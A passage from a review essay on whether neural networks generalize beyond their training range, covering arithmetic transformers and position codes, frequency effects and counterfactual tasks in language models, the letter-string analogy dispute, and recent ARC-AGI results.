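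*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) made success much less dependent on the random seed. All the trained networks handled inputs 100 times longer than those in training with less than 1% error. Networks with an error rate that low could still fail on long carries if the test did not deliberately include such cases.

### School mathematics in two test sets

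*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) tested general-purpose networks that read questions as text. A program generated two million training questions for each of many topics from the British school curriculum, including arithmetic, algebra and probability. The interpolation test used questions of the same kinds, at most 2% of which had appeared in training. The extrapolation test went beyond the training questions in one respect at a time, such as the size of the numbers or how many there were. An answer counted as correct only if every character was right.

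A transformer scored 76% on interpolation and 50% on extrapolation, and the best LSTM scored 58% and 42%. Only some topics had an extrapolation version, so the gap between the two scores does not measure how much accuracy fell outside the training range. The results for single topics are more useful. The networks did well at adding and subtracting larger numbers than in training but failed completely at adding more numbers together than in training.

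Saxton and colleagues suspected that the networks combined all the numbers at once instead of keeping a running total. An error within the training range fits this. Both kinds of network correctly added as many as six 1s but answered 6 when given seven, although they had trained on sums of up to ten numbers and could solve long ones with large, varied terms. The transformer also scored 90% or more on questions that used only addition and subtraction, or only multiplication and division, but about 50% on questions that mixed all four with brackets, which require intermediate results.

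The success with larger numbers contrasts with most later findings. These networks may have succeeded because they had also trained on other topics, whose questions could be up to 160 characters long, so their training included late positions in a string.

### Perfect at five digits, lost at six

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained transformers only on addition of numbers with up to five digits. All the models reached 100% accuracy on new sums of that length. The table shows their accuracy on longer numbers, averaged over three runs.

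| Position code | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Relative | 100% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 21.3% |
| Relative, larger network | 98.9% | 74.6% | 47.3% | 0.4% |

These networks differ mainly in how they represent order. Attention by itself ignores the order of symbols, so designers add a position code. An absolute code gives each position its own list of numbers, which the network adds to the embedding of the symbol there. Jelassi and colleagues explain that the network then has to learn the rules of addition separately for every position. In their training data, the sixth place of each number held only a padding symbol, so the network never had to add anything there. Marcus's copying network was in the same situation when the last digit was always 0.

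If the test string is longer than any in training, the model lacks even a code for the new positions. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes learned absolute position codes as undefined beyond the trained lengths.

A relative code depends only on the distance between two symbols, so a rule learned at one place can apply at another. The format of the problems helped because Jelassi and colleagues padded every number to the same width in training and testing, which kept matching digits of equally long numbers a constant distance apart. Without padding, that distance would have grown with the length of the numbers.

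Relative codes did not help with multiplication. Jelassi and colleagues solved that problem by replacing a small part of the training set with long examples, a method they call priming. With 50 long problems among 5,000, networks trained mostly on five-digit by three-digit products could multiply 35-digit by three-digit numbers. Remarkably few examples were enough, but they brought 35-digit numbers within the training range.

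### Reversed digits, place labels and luck

A transformer that writes its answer one digit at a time from left to right has a further difficulty. The first digit of 47,586 + 52,417 depends on the units, because a carry starts there and runs through every place. Replacing the final 7 with 3 changes every digit of the answer, from 100,003 to 99,999. If the network writes the units first, each step needs only one digit from each number and the previous carry.

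*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) showed how much the order of the answer's digits matters even when the numbers are no longer than those in training. On three-digit sums, a small transformer that wrote its answers in the usual order levelled off slightly above 85% accuracy with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it went abruptly from being unable to add to adding perfectly as the number of examples grew.

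Even when the digits are reversed, the network still has to work out which ones belong together. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) examined transformers' errors on 11-digit sums after training on 10 digits. The transformers often added a neighboring digit instead of the correct one. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry, so finding the right digits was a greater problem than carrying, at least on random sums.

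A transformer cannot easily find a digit by its neighbours either, because the same digits recur in a long number. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) cites a related result that transformers can copy strings longer than those in training if no symbol repeats, but fail if symbols do repeat. Zhou and colleagues used an existing remedy called index hints, which places a letter before each digit so that each place has a unique label the network can search for. For example, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1.

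They combined these labels with reversed digits and a flexible relative position code called FIRE, and varied the positions at random during training. After training on up to 40 digits, their best network was more than 98% accurate at 100 digits. Without the labels, no position code they tried worked beyond the trained lengths.

That score is the best of ten runs. All ten had almost no training error and were perfect at the trained lengths, yet their accuracy on longer numbers varied greatly, and two were close to zero at 100 digits. The order of the training examples also made a large difference, even with the same starting weights. A researcher could not have identified the successful network from its scores on numbers up to 40 digits long.

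### The same position for the same place

Two groups built the labels into the position code instead. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) wrote all numbers with the units first and gave each digit a code for its position within its number, so all units digits share one code, all tens digits share the next, and so on. They named these codes Abacus Embeddings.

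Each position code still has to occur in training. McLeish and colleagues therefore started numbering the digits at a random value between 1 and k for each batch of training problems, and at 1 in the test. With k = 101 and numbers of up to 20 digits, the highest position in training is 101 + 19 = 120. Five networks trained this way were all at least 95% accurate on sums of up to 120 digits. With smaller values of k, accuracy held only for shorter sums. The 120-digit sums were longer than any in training, but training had covered every position in them.

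Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, independently developed almost the same method. They reversed only the answer, padded shorter numbers with zeros, and gave digits with the same place value the same position. After training on numbers of at most 10 digits, at least half of their eight runs exceeded 95% accuracy on numbers of up to 70 digits. That length rose to 135 digits after training on up to 20 digits, and to 200, the longest tested, after training on up to 30.

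One of their comparison networks used ordinary absolute positions with a random start. Its training also covered all the positions, but matching digits did not share a position, and it failed to generalize well. Covering every position in training is therefore not enough, and the network also needs information about which digits match.

The reversed answer also simplifies carrying. In the tens place of the worked example, 8 + 1 is 9, but the digit already written is 0, so a carry must have come in and another must go on to the hundreds. The network can compute the outgoing carry from the two digits being added and the answer digit below them, however long the chain of carries is. Cho and colleagues found that a trained network attended to these three digits.

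### How much of the procedure the designers supply

Zhou and colleagues divide addition into finding the right digits and adding them with the carry. They consider the adding easier because it has a limited number of cases. There are ten possible digits in each number and either a carry or none, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and a network can memorise them all. A long sum is hard because the network must apply these cases at the right places and in the right order, and the successful methods supply much of the information about place and order.

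| Study | Longest in training | Longest in test | Accuracy there | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and Sutskever | 20 binary digits | 2,000 | 100%, best of 729 runs | units first, same weights at every place, more steps for longer inputs |
| Jelassi and colleagues | 5 digits | 20 | 21%, mean of 3 runs | fixed width, relative positions |
| Zhou and colleagues | 40 digits | 100 | over 98%, best of 10 runs | units first, a label for each place |
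| McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | 120 | at least 95% in 5 runs | units first, a position code for each place |
| Cho and colleagues | 30 digits | 200 | over 95%, median of 8 runs | units first in the answer, equal lengths, shared positions |

Cho and colleagues describe their method as a way to put the known structure of a task into a transformer, and they leave finding such structure automatically to future work. Children get similar help, since teachers show them how to write numbers in columns and start on the right. But people who have learned this can usually tell which digits match without labels, which these networks could not do.

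In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, the same group (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) later supplied more of the procedure for harder problems by having the network write down running totals. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with its digits reversed, so that every step adds only two numbers. A second set of position codes marks which number to add next. After training on up to ten numbers of up to ten digits, the median network was at least 90% accurate on 30 numbers of 30 digits. The networks of Saxton and colleagues had failed completely at adding more numbers than they were trained on. With the same running totals but ordinary position codes, networks failed at 13 numbers of 13 digits.

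Multiplication remained harder. With a similar method, networks trained to multiply numbers of up to ten digits reached a median accuracy of about 79% on 20-digit by 15-digit multiplication.

### Which operations carry over to more digits

Xu, Zhao and colleagues offer a theory of why addition transfers to longer numbers more easily than multiplication. Moving every digit of 34 + 52 = 86 one place to the left gives 340 + 520 = 860, which is also true. The rule for a digit is therefore the same at every place, and a network whose position code treats all places alike can apply it at places it has never used. In multiplication, the rule involves more digits as the numbers get longer. Besides any carries, the hundreds digit of a product depends on three pairs of digits (units with hundreds, tens with tens, hundreds with units), and the ten-thousands digit depends on five.

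With absolute positions, the theory predicts that a network trained on n-digit numbers learns

f(a, b) = (a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ)

where "mod" stands for the remainder after division. In other words, it adds the last n digits and ignores the rest. After training on four digits, it would answer 47,586 + 52,417 with 7,586 + 2,417 = 10,003. The networks that Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained did behave in this way.

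This explains a puzzling result for modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Jelassi and colleagues had found that transformers could do modular addition on longer numbers than those in training when the modulus was 100 but not when it was 101. The remainder after division by 100 is the last two digits, so a network that ignores all higher digits still gets the right answer. With 101, every digit affects the remainder. For example, 10,000 leaves a remainder of 1, so adding 10,000 to a number changes the answer.

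The theory also predicts how often the network will be right by accident. By ignoring the leading digits, it leaves out k × 10ⁿ, where k is the sum of the two numbers those digits form. Its answer is correct only if the modulus p divides k × 10ⁿ. With p = 150 and n = 4, this happens when k is a multiple of 3, or about a third of the time. In general, the accuracy on sufficiently long numbers is

gcd(p, 10ⁿ) / p

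where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For p = 101, k must be a multiple of 101. With one extra digit per number, k is at most 9 + 9 = 18, so the network should always be wrong. With two extra digits, k can reach 198, and accuracy should rise to about 1%. The results of networks trained on four-digit numbers follow the predictions closely:

| Modulus | 4 digits (training) | 5 digits | 6 digits | 9 digits | Predicted for long numbers |
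|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.99% |
| 150 | 100% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 33.7% | 33.3% |
| 200 | 100% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 93.5% | 100% |
| 201 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.50% |

The perfect score for 100 is therefore no evidence that the network can process nine-digit numbers. It ignores five of the nine digits, and the task can be solved without them.

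The theory is less successful for relative positions. It predicts that a network trained on n digits will fail only when a carry passes through at least n − 1 places, which has a probability below 1 in 10ⁿ⁻¹. For five digits that is less than 1 in 10,000, yet the accuracy of Jelassi and colleagues' networks fell to 21% at 20 digits. The theorem assumes unlimited training, so it describes what such a network could learn but does not explain why accuracy falls in real ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues relied on published results for relative positions and ran their own addition experiments only with absolute ones.

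### Work up to 2026

Later researchers looked for position codes that do not require knowing the task. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) replace the whole-number positions 1, 2, 3 and so on with random decimal values during training, so that longer inputs no longer bring unfamiliar positions. This method does not mark which digits match, which addition also needed in the experiments of Cho and colleagues.

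Researchers still disagree about whether transformers need an explicit position code. A one-layer transformer needs one to add correctly. Without position information, it must begin its answers to 12+34= and 21+43= with the same digit, because the two strings contain the same symbols and end with the same one, but the sums are 46 and 64. Cho and colleagues calculated that a one-layer transformer without position information could get at most 0.13% of five-digit sums right. Deeper transformers can infer some order if each symbol attends only to earlier ones, and *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) questions the need for an explicit code. Rotary codes, which are common in open language models, represent position by rotating the network's internal lists of numbers. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* cites evidence that they may make length generalization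 worse.

Some specialised models have gone far beyond the lengths in the table. A very small transformer in *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (2024) made no errors in testing when adding numbers of up to a thousand digits. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), longer training improved length generalization for both addition and multiplication, in binary and in decimal. The 5,000-digit sums in *Differentiable Exact Learning* extend decimal addition furthest among these studies.

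Dependence on the seed still affects how researchers report such results. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares position codes on several tasks, with inputs up to eight times as long as the longest in training. It scores each configuration by the greatest length that any of its five seeds reached, so a design that reaches a given length in only one run gets the same score as one that reaches it in all five.

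## Language models: tests when the training data are unknown

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the training examples, so they knew which test problems lay outside the training range. Researchers rarely know this for language models, which are networks, now usually transformers, that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Much of their training text comes from the internet. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reports that GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early models, learned from more than 400 billion such pieces. When such a model solves a sum or an analogy, it may have learned the relation or only reproduced an answer from its training text.

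### Why the training range is hard to state

Wang and colleagues found a likely case of recall in GPT-3. When they asked it for 12345678 + 87654321, it correctly answered 99999999. They then removed the last digit of the second number, and GPT-3 gave the same answer, although the correct sum was now 21111110. They guessed that the first sum appears on many web pages and the second does not, but they could not check this because OpenAI has not released the training data.

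A complete copy of the data would not settle such questions either. The numbers in web text have no clear upper limit. They include prices, dates, telephone numbers and scientific tables, so nearly every number short enough for a convenient test has occurred somewhere. Hodel and West (2023) point out in *Response* that even researchers with access to the data could hardly confirm that they contain neither a test problem nor anything derived from that problem. A search for "27 + 35" would miss a page that explains the same sum in words.

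Problems that a language model has never seen are easy to find, but they may still fall within its training range. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a random pair has almost certainly never appeared in print. If the model has read many other sums of that length, however, the new sum is like a randomly held-out problem, which a learner can solve without extrapolating.

Researchers have used two substitutes for a known training range. When the training data are public, some count how often the items in a problem occur in them. Others change the rules of a familiar task so that the usual answer becomes wrong.

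### Counting how often a number occurs

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested three language models that the research group EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of English text. The researchers counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile, and how often two numbers appear within five words of each other. They then asked the models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. Most questions came with a few solved examples.

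To measure the effect of frequency, they ranked the first numbers by how often they occur and calculated

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples, the largest model got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on the most frequent numbers than on the least frequent ones. It must therefore have scored at least 77.6% on the most frequent numbers and at most 22.4% on the least frequent ones. For addition, it scored 88.2% with a gap of 16.8 points. The gaps grew to 89.9 points for multiplication and 21.9 points for addition when the researchers ranked problems by how often the first number occurs near the correct answer. With sixteen solved examples, the gap for multiplication was still 73.3 points.

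Even the rarer numbers in this test occur millions of times in the Pile, so all of them are within the training range. A model that had learned to multiply should have handled them all about equally well. The result shows that a language model can fail on values well inside its training range, which a test of extrapolation alone would not reveal.

Part of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than frequency, because small and round numbers such as 2, 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply. This objection applies less to Razeghi and colleagues' comparison of 23 and 24, which are almost equally large. Accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24, the more frequent number.

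One task, converting decades into years, showed almost no gap. The models only had to append a zero, and the largest one was nearly perfect after eight examples. Razeghi and colleagues think the task was simple enough for the model to generalize, though they may also have counted the wrong items.

### Making the familiar answer wrong

The other method does not require access to the data. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took tasks that language models did well and changed one of the usual conditions while keeping the general procedure the same. One of what they called counterfactual tasks was addition in number bases other than ten.

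In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In the sum 27 + 35, the final digits add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the answer ends in 3 and 1 carries to the next place. That place gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. In base 10 the same digits give 62, so a model that repeats its training data will answer 62. Sums in which no place reaches nine, such as 23 + 14 = 37, have the same answer in both bases, so they cannot show whether a model is adding in base 9.

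The table shows how often GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly. To check that it understood the instructions, the researchers also asked it for the number that follows a given one, which requires knowing which digit is the highest.

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Asked to think step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
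| Step by step, with 16 solved examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Check: next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

The other three models in the study scored at least 98.7% on the plain question in base 10 and at most 6.6% in base 9. They also did worse than GPT-4 on the check, so some of their errors may come from not understanding what base 9 is. That misunderstanding explains less of GPT-4's difficulty, since it passed the check 90% of the time.

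The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10. Wu and colleagues read this as a sign of memorisation, because performance depended on how common a base is rather than how close it is to base 10. The result agrees with the frequency effects in the Pile.

But a low score in base 9 does not show that a model has merely memorised sums. A pocket calculator adds any decimal numbers that fit its display, and it would fail this test too. Adding two digits and a possible carry in base 9 involves 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 cases, and in half of them the result differs from base 10. A network that had learned the base-10 cases and the order in which to apply them would have a real procedure for addition, but it would work only in base 10.

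Results for longer numbers make this reading plausible. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, compared with 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute the slow decline in base 10 to memorisation, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the model is more likely to have memorised the small steps than the sums.

Sixteen solved examples raised GPT-4's score in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% without any change to its weights. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained and that further examples seemed to help less and less. Still, the improvement shows that the model could adapt most of its procedure to a new base.

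Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 might be harder than base 10 because it has one more digit, and that nobody knows how often the changed tasks occur in the training data. They also note that they did not test people, who might also do worse in an unfamiliar base when short of time. Models that did well on the usual tasks also tended to do well on the changed ones, and Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

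### The dispute over letter strings

Letter-string analogies go back to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. For example, if a b c d turns into a b c e, what does i j k l turn into? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

A shuffled alphabet makes the familiar answer to such a problem wrong. In the one Hodel and West used, the first half runs x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and the second half runs a h v g m u o p d i c s e.

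Suppose x y l k turns into x y l w. In this alphabet, w follows k, so the last letter has again moved one step. For t n j r the answer is t n j q, because q follows r. Someone who used the ordinary alphabet would answer t n j s. The problem keeps the relation "one step further" but applies it to familiar letters in a new order.

The dispute began with a 2022 study led by Taylor Webb, who had earlier proposed temporal context normalization. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 and 57 students letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet. Each problem changed a string in one of six ways, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters. In the harder problems, the second string also differed in kind from the first, for instance by using numbers, doubling each letter or running backwards. The researchers called each such difference a generalization.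 GPT-3 scored above the students' average, and both did worse on problems with more generalizations.

GPT-3 also scored above the average of 40 students on digit matrices, a text version of Raven's puzzles that Webb and colleagues invented for the study. The students' scores varied widely, and the best student solved every matrix. GPT-3 was tested "zero-shot", meaning that it received no training or solved examples for the problems. Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

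Hodel and West objected that GPT-3's training data might have included letter-string problems, a possibility Webb and colleagues had acknowledged to reviewers. They gave 121 students six problems of the original kind, six with steps of two letters instead of one, and six that had the larger steps and also used the shuffled alphabet. The students did about equally well on all three sets. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of problem.

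GPT-3 did about as well as before on removing a repeated letter and on sorting. In those problems, every letter of the answer is already in the question, so the model doesn't have to find a new one in the alphabet. Hodel and West took the failures as evidence that GPT-3's original success came from its training data. They had also checked that it could use the shuffled alphabet with steps of one letter, but passing required only 30% of the original accuracy, and GPT-3 fell short of that on one kind of problem.

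### Lewis and Mitchell's larger test

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the amount of shuffling. Some of their alphabets had 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others consisted entirely of non-letter symbols. They tested 263 people, with 14 problems each, and three OpenAI models. The table gives the average accuracy over all alphabets, except that it leaves out the symbol alphabets for problems with two or three generalizations and, for GPT-3, also for problems with one.

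| Solver | No generalization | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as more letters changed position and worst with symbols. The difference shrank on harder problems. People's accuracy also dropped sharply when a problem combined symbols with one generalization, and both people and models did poorly with three generalizations, whatever the alphabet. So the evidence that people extend the relation to a new alphabet and these models do not comes mainly from the easy problems.

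### The reply: an error in counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's study. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as the ability to see the relation, because the solver must work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to count badly. For example, Wang and colleagues trained BART to count between 10 and 99 copies of a letter. It was right in 316 of 320 tests when only the character was new, but in none of 1,710 when the number of copies was also outside that range.

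Webb and colleagues therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. In one problem, q a h v became q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. Without being told to use code or look at positions, it wrote a program that looked up the letters' positions. Counting from 0, v is at position 15 and m at 17, so the last letter moves two places. GPT-4 then moved from f at position 6 to t at position 8 and correctly answered k w b t.

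GPT-4 with code did about as well as the 196 people in the comparison, who each solved six problems. It did significantly worse without code. Judging by the errors listed in the study, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two. It failed all 20 problems that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, although in 16 of them it followed another rule that also fitted the example.

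One difficulty with this kind of test is that an example can fit rules other than the intended one. If x k l y w turns into x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters by the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters produces the same change. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j, and only the sorted answer counts as correct. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, about 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors.

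The experiment supports the counting explanation, but the two conditions differed in more than access to code. Without code, GPT-4 had to answer with no explanation. With code, it was free to write out its reasoning and usually did, which may account for some of the improvement. The best evidence for counting comes from ten problems in which the model had to extend a sequence by a step of two. In nine of them, GPT-4 assumed a step of one instead of running code to measure it, and got all nine wrong. It measured the step in the tenth and got it right.

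The explanation is also weaker for steps of one letter. To find what follows r, a solver only needs to locate r in the list and read the next letter, without counting. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could usually do this.

Lewis and Mitchell also found a failure in digit matrices, which don't involve an alphabet. In one of these puzzles, the rows might be 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, so the answer is 6. When they moved the blank to other places, such as the middle of the grid, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 had correctly named the position of the blank in all nine of their checks, so it apparently understood the format. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected people or GPT-4, so what the model had learned carried over to new symbols but not to new positions of the blank.

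### What each side concedes

Webb and colleagues accept that GPT-4 without code does poorly on shuffled alphabets, that people do not need to write a program to count, and that test scores alone will not explain how the models solve analogies. The version of GPT-4 they tested was trained on data up to December 2023, when Hodel and West's problems were already online, so they repeated the test with a new alphabet. The scores were nearly identical.

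Hodel and West concede that comparing a model with people cannot settle whether the model reasons. They note that adults would outperform children on these problems, yet nobody would conclude that children cannot reason by analogy. The same point weakens the argument that GPT-3 can reason by analogy because it outscored students. Lewis and Mitchell did not test prompts that ask for written reasoning or models trained to reason at length, so their results do not apply to either.

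The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about which ability the test should measure. Finding positions is part of the task if the test should measure whether a model can apply the relation correctly to unfamiliar material, but it is a distraction that experimenters should remove if the test should measure only whether the model recognizes the relation. The moved-blank result is harder to reconcile with Webb and colleagues' position, because no separate ability such as counting obviously explains it.

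### Matrices with larger values

I-RAVEN-X is closer to the range tests of earlier sections. It extends I-RAVEN, the repaired set of Raven-type puzzles, and gives the attributes as numbers in text, so the model does not have to interpret pictures. Michael Hersche, Giacomo Camposampiero and colleagues designed it with rows of ten panels instead of three, and up to 1,000 possible values instead of about 10. In their 2024 study, *Towards Learning to Reason*, the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama-3 on puzzles with arithmetic rules fell below 10% as the range grew.

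The same group then tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.6% on I-RAVEN and 17.0% on the hardest version of I-RAVEN-X, where guessing would give 12.5%. DeepSeek's R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. These low scores don't measure the effect of larger values alone, because the hardest version also added irrelevant attributes and replaced exact values with probabilities to imitate imperfect vision. The group's later study of the benchmark found that reasoning models handled longer rows and wider ranges better than ordinary language models did, but still had serious difficulty with uncertain values.

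A range of 1,000 is larger than the range in the original puzzles, but numbers up to 1,000 are very common on the web, so this test probably does not go beyond the range of a language model's training data.

### New puzzles in 2026

All these scores are now out of date. The newest model in the letter-string dispute is a version of GPT-4 with training data from 2023, and the reasoning models in the I-RAVEN-X study are from early 2025. Much stronger models have since appeared, and their developers often report results on the ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet started.

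In ARC-AGI-2, a few examples show how one coloured grid turns into another, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. Each puzzle is an analogy of the form A:B::C:D, with a new relation. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

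The score depends heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the provider adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The table adds ARC Prize's other figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It also includes the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

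| Model | Test | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | provider adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | provider adapter | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3 | standard | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | – | 95.8% |

Comparing Claude Fable 5.2's 79% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% would be misleading, because Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead when both models use the same setup. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in attributing GPT-6 Astra's top score to the surrounding software. According to ARC Prize, this software, an adapter, preserves what the model has already worked out but does not supply the rules of any game. The model still has to discover the rules, though it does so much better when it has access to its earlier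 reasoning.

These results show that current models can work out unfamiliar rules from a small amount of experience, which is more than GPT-4 had to do in any test with shuffled alphabets. But they do not replace a test that changes only the range. When Webb, Dulberg and colleagues moved their squares from one region to the next, the relation stayed the same and only the values changed, by a known amount, so a drop in accuracy had a known cause. A new game differs from earlier ones in its rules, goal, layout and symbols at once, and it has no matching game inside the training range for comparison. A failure could therefore have many causes, and a success does not show how far the model's rule would extend.

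Whether a puzzle is new to a model also depends on the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect. Even if the puzzles are secret, the model may have been trained on similar ones. An experimenter could combine the approaches by changing only one quantity in a game that a model has solved, such as the size of the board or the number of objects, until the model fails.

### Whether tools and written reasoning count

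A model that runs a program can add 5,000-digit numbers or look up a symbol in an alphabet of any length. Whether this counts as having learned the relation depends on what the tool supplies. In the letter-string problems, the program found positions in the alphabet, while GPT-4 supplied the relation by working out that the last letter moves two places and that the same step applies to the second string. In base-9 addition, a programming language can convert the numbers, add them and convert the result back. The model then only has to recognise which operation is needed, much as Curry's arithmetic unit only had to select between calculations that its designer had built in.

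A program is useful as evidence because people can read it. GPT-4's program for the problem above adds 2 to the position of any letter, so it clearly does not depend on the letters in the example. The program also handles e, the last letter of the shuffled alphabet, although the problem does not define what comes two places after it. It returns to the beginning of the alphabet and gives y, but another solver could reasonably have said that there is no answer.

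When a network reasons in writing, it produces every step itself instead of relying on an outside program. The text serves as its memory, like the running totals that let the networks of Cho and colleagues add more numbers than they had in training. People who can add also use paper for long sums, so using written steps does not show that a network cannot add. But writing steps down does not guarantee that they follow the right procedure. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step made it more accurate in base 9 but less accurate in base 8.

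GPT-6 Astra's notes on the games are more systematic. ARC Prize found that it wrote a game's rules in logical form and invented a shorthand to track the situation. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, sees this as vindicating his long-standing view that such systems need symbolic models of the world. He adds that the key question is how robust the ability is, which nobody yet knows.

A range test could help to show whether a model fails because it has not found the relation or because it cannot look up positions in a long list, provided that the model has the same tools at every length. For example, an experimenter could give a model shuffled alphabets of 26, 100 and 1,000 symbols, first with code, then with written reasoning only, and then with neither. If accuracy stayed high on the longer alphabets only with code, the model would have found the relation but could not apply it to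 long lists by itself. If accuracy fell even with code, looking up positions would not be the main obstacle.

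## From test scores to claims about what was learned

When a network answers well inside its training range and badly outside it, researchers often conclude that it never learned the relation. The argument behind this conclusion has three premises:

1. A learner that has learned a relation applies it correctly to new values.
2. The test changes only the values.
3. The network fails the test.

If all three premises are true, the network has not learned the relation. An experimenter can establish the failure by measuring it in several networks with different seeds. The other two are harder to establish and do not always hold.

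### Correct rules on limited machinery

A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display has a correct procedure for addition but cannot add 1 to 99,999,999, because the answer has nine digits, so this failure does not show that it has only memorised sums. Marcus made a similar point in a 1998 footnote, in reply to the psychologists Keith Holyoak and John Hummel. They had argued that the networks he criticised could not even represent identity, because they could copy only a finite set of items. Marcus answered that a computer program whose numbers stop at 2⁶⁴ cannot copy 2⁶⁴ + 1 either, and that people also have finite resources, so such limits cannot decide between theories of the mind.

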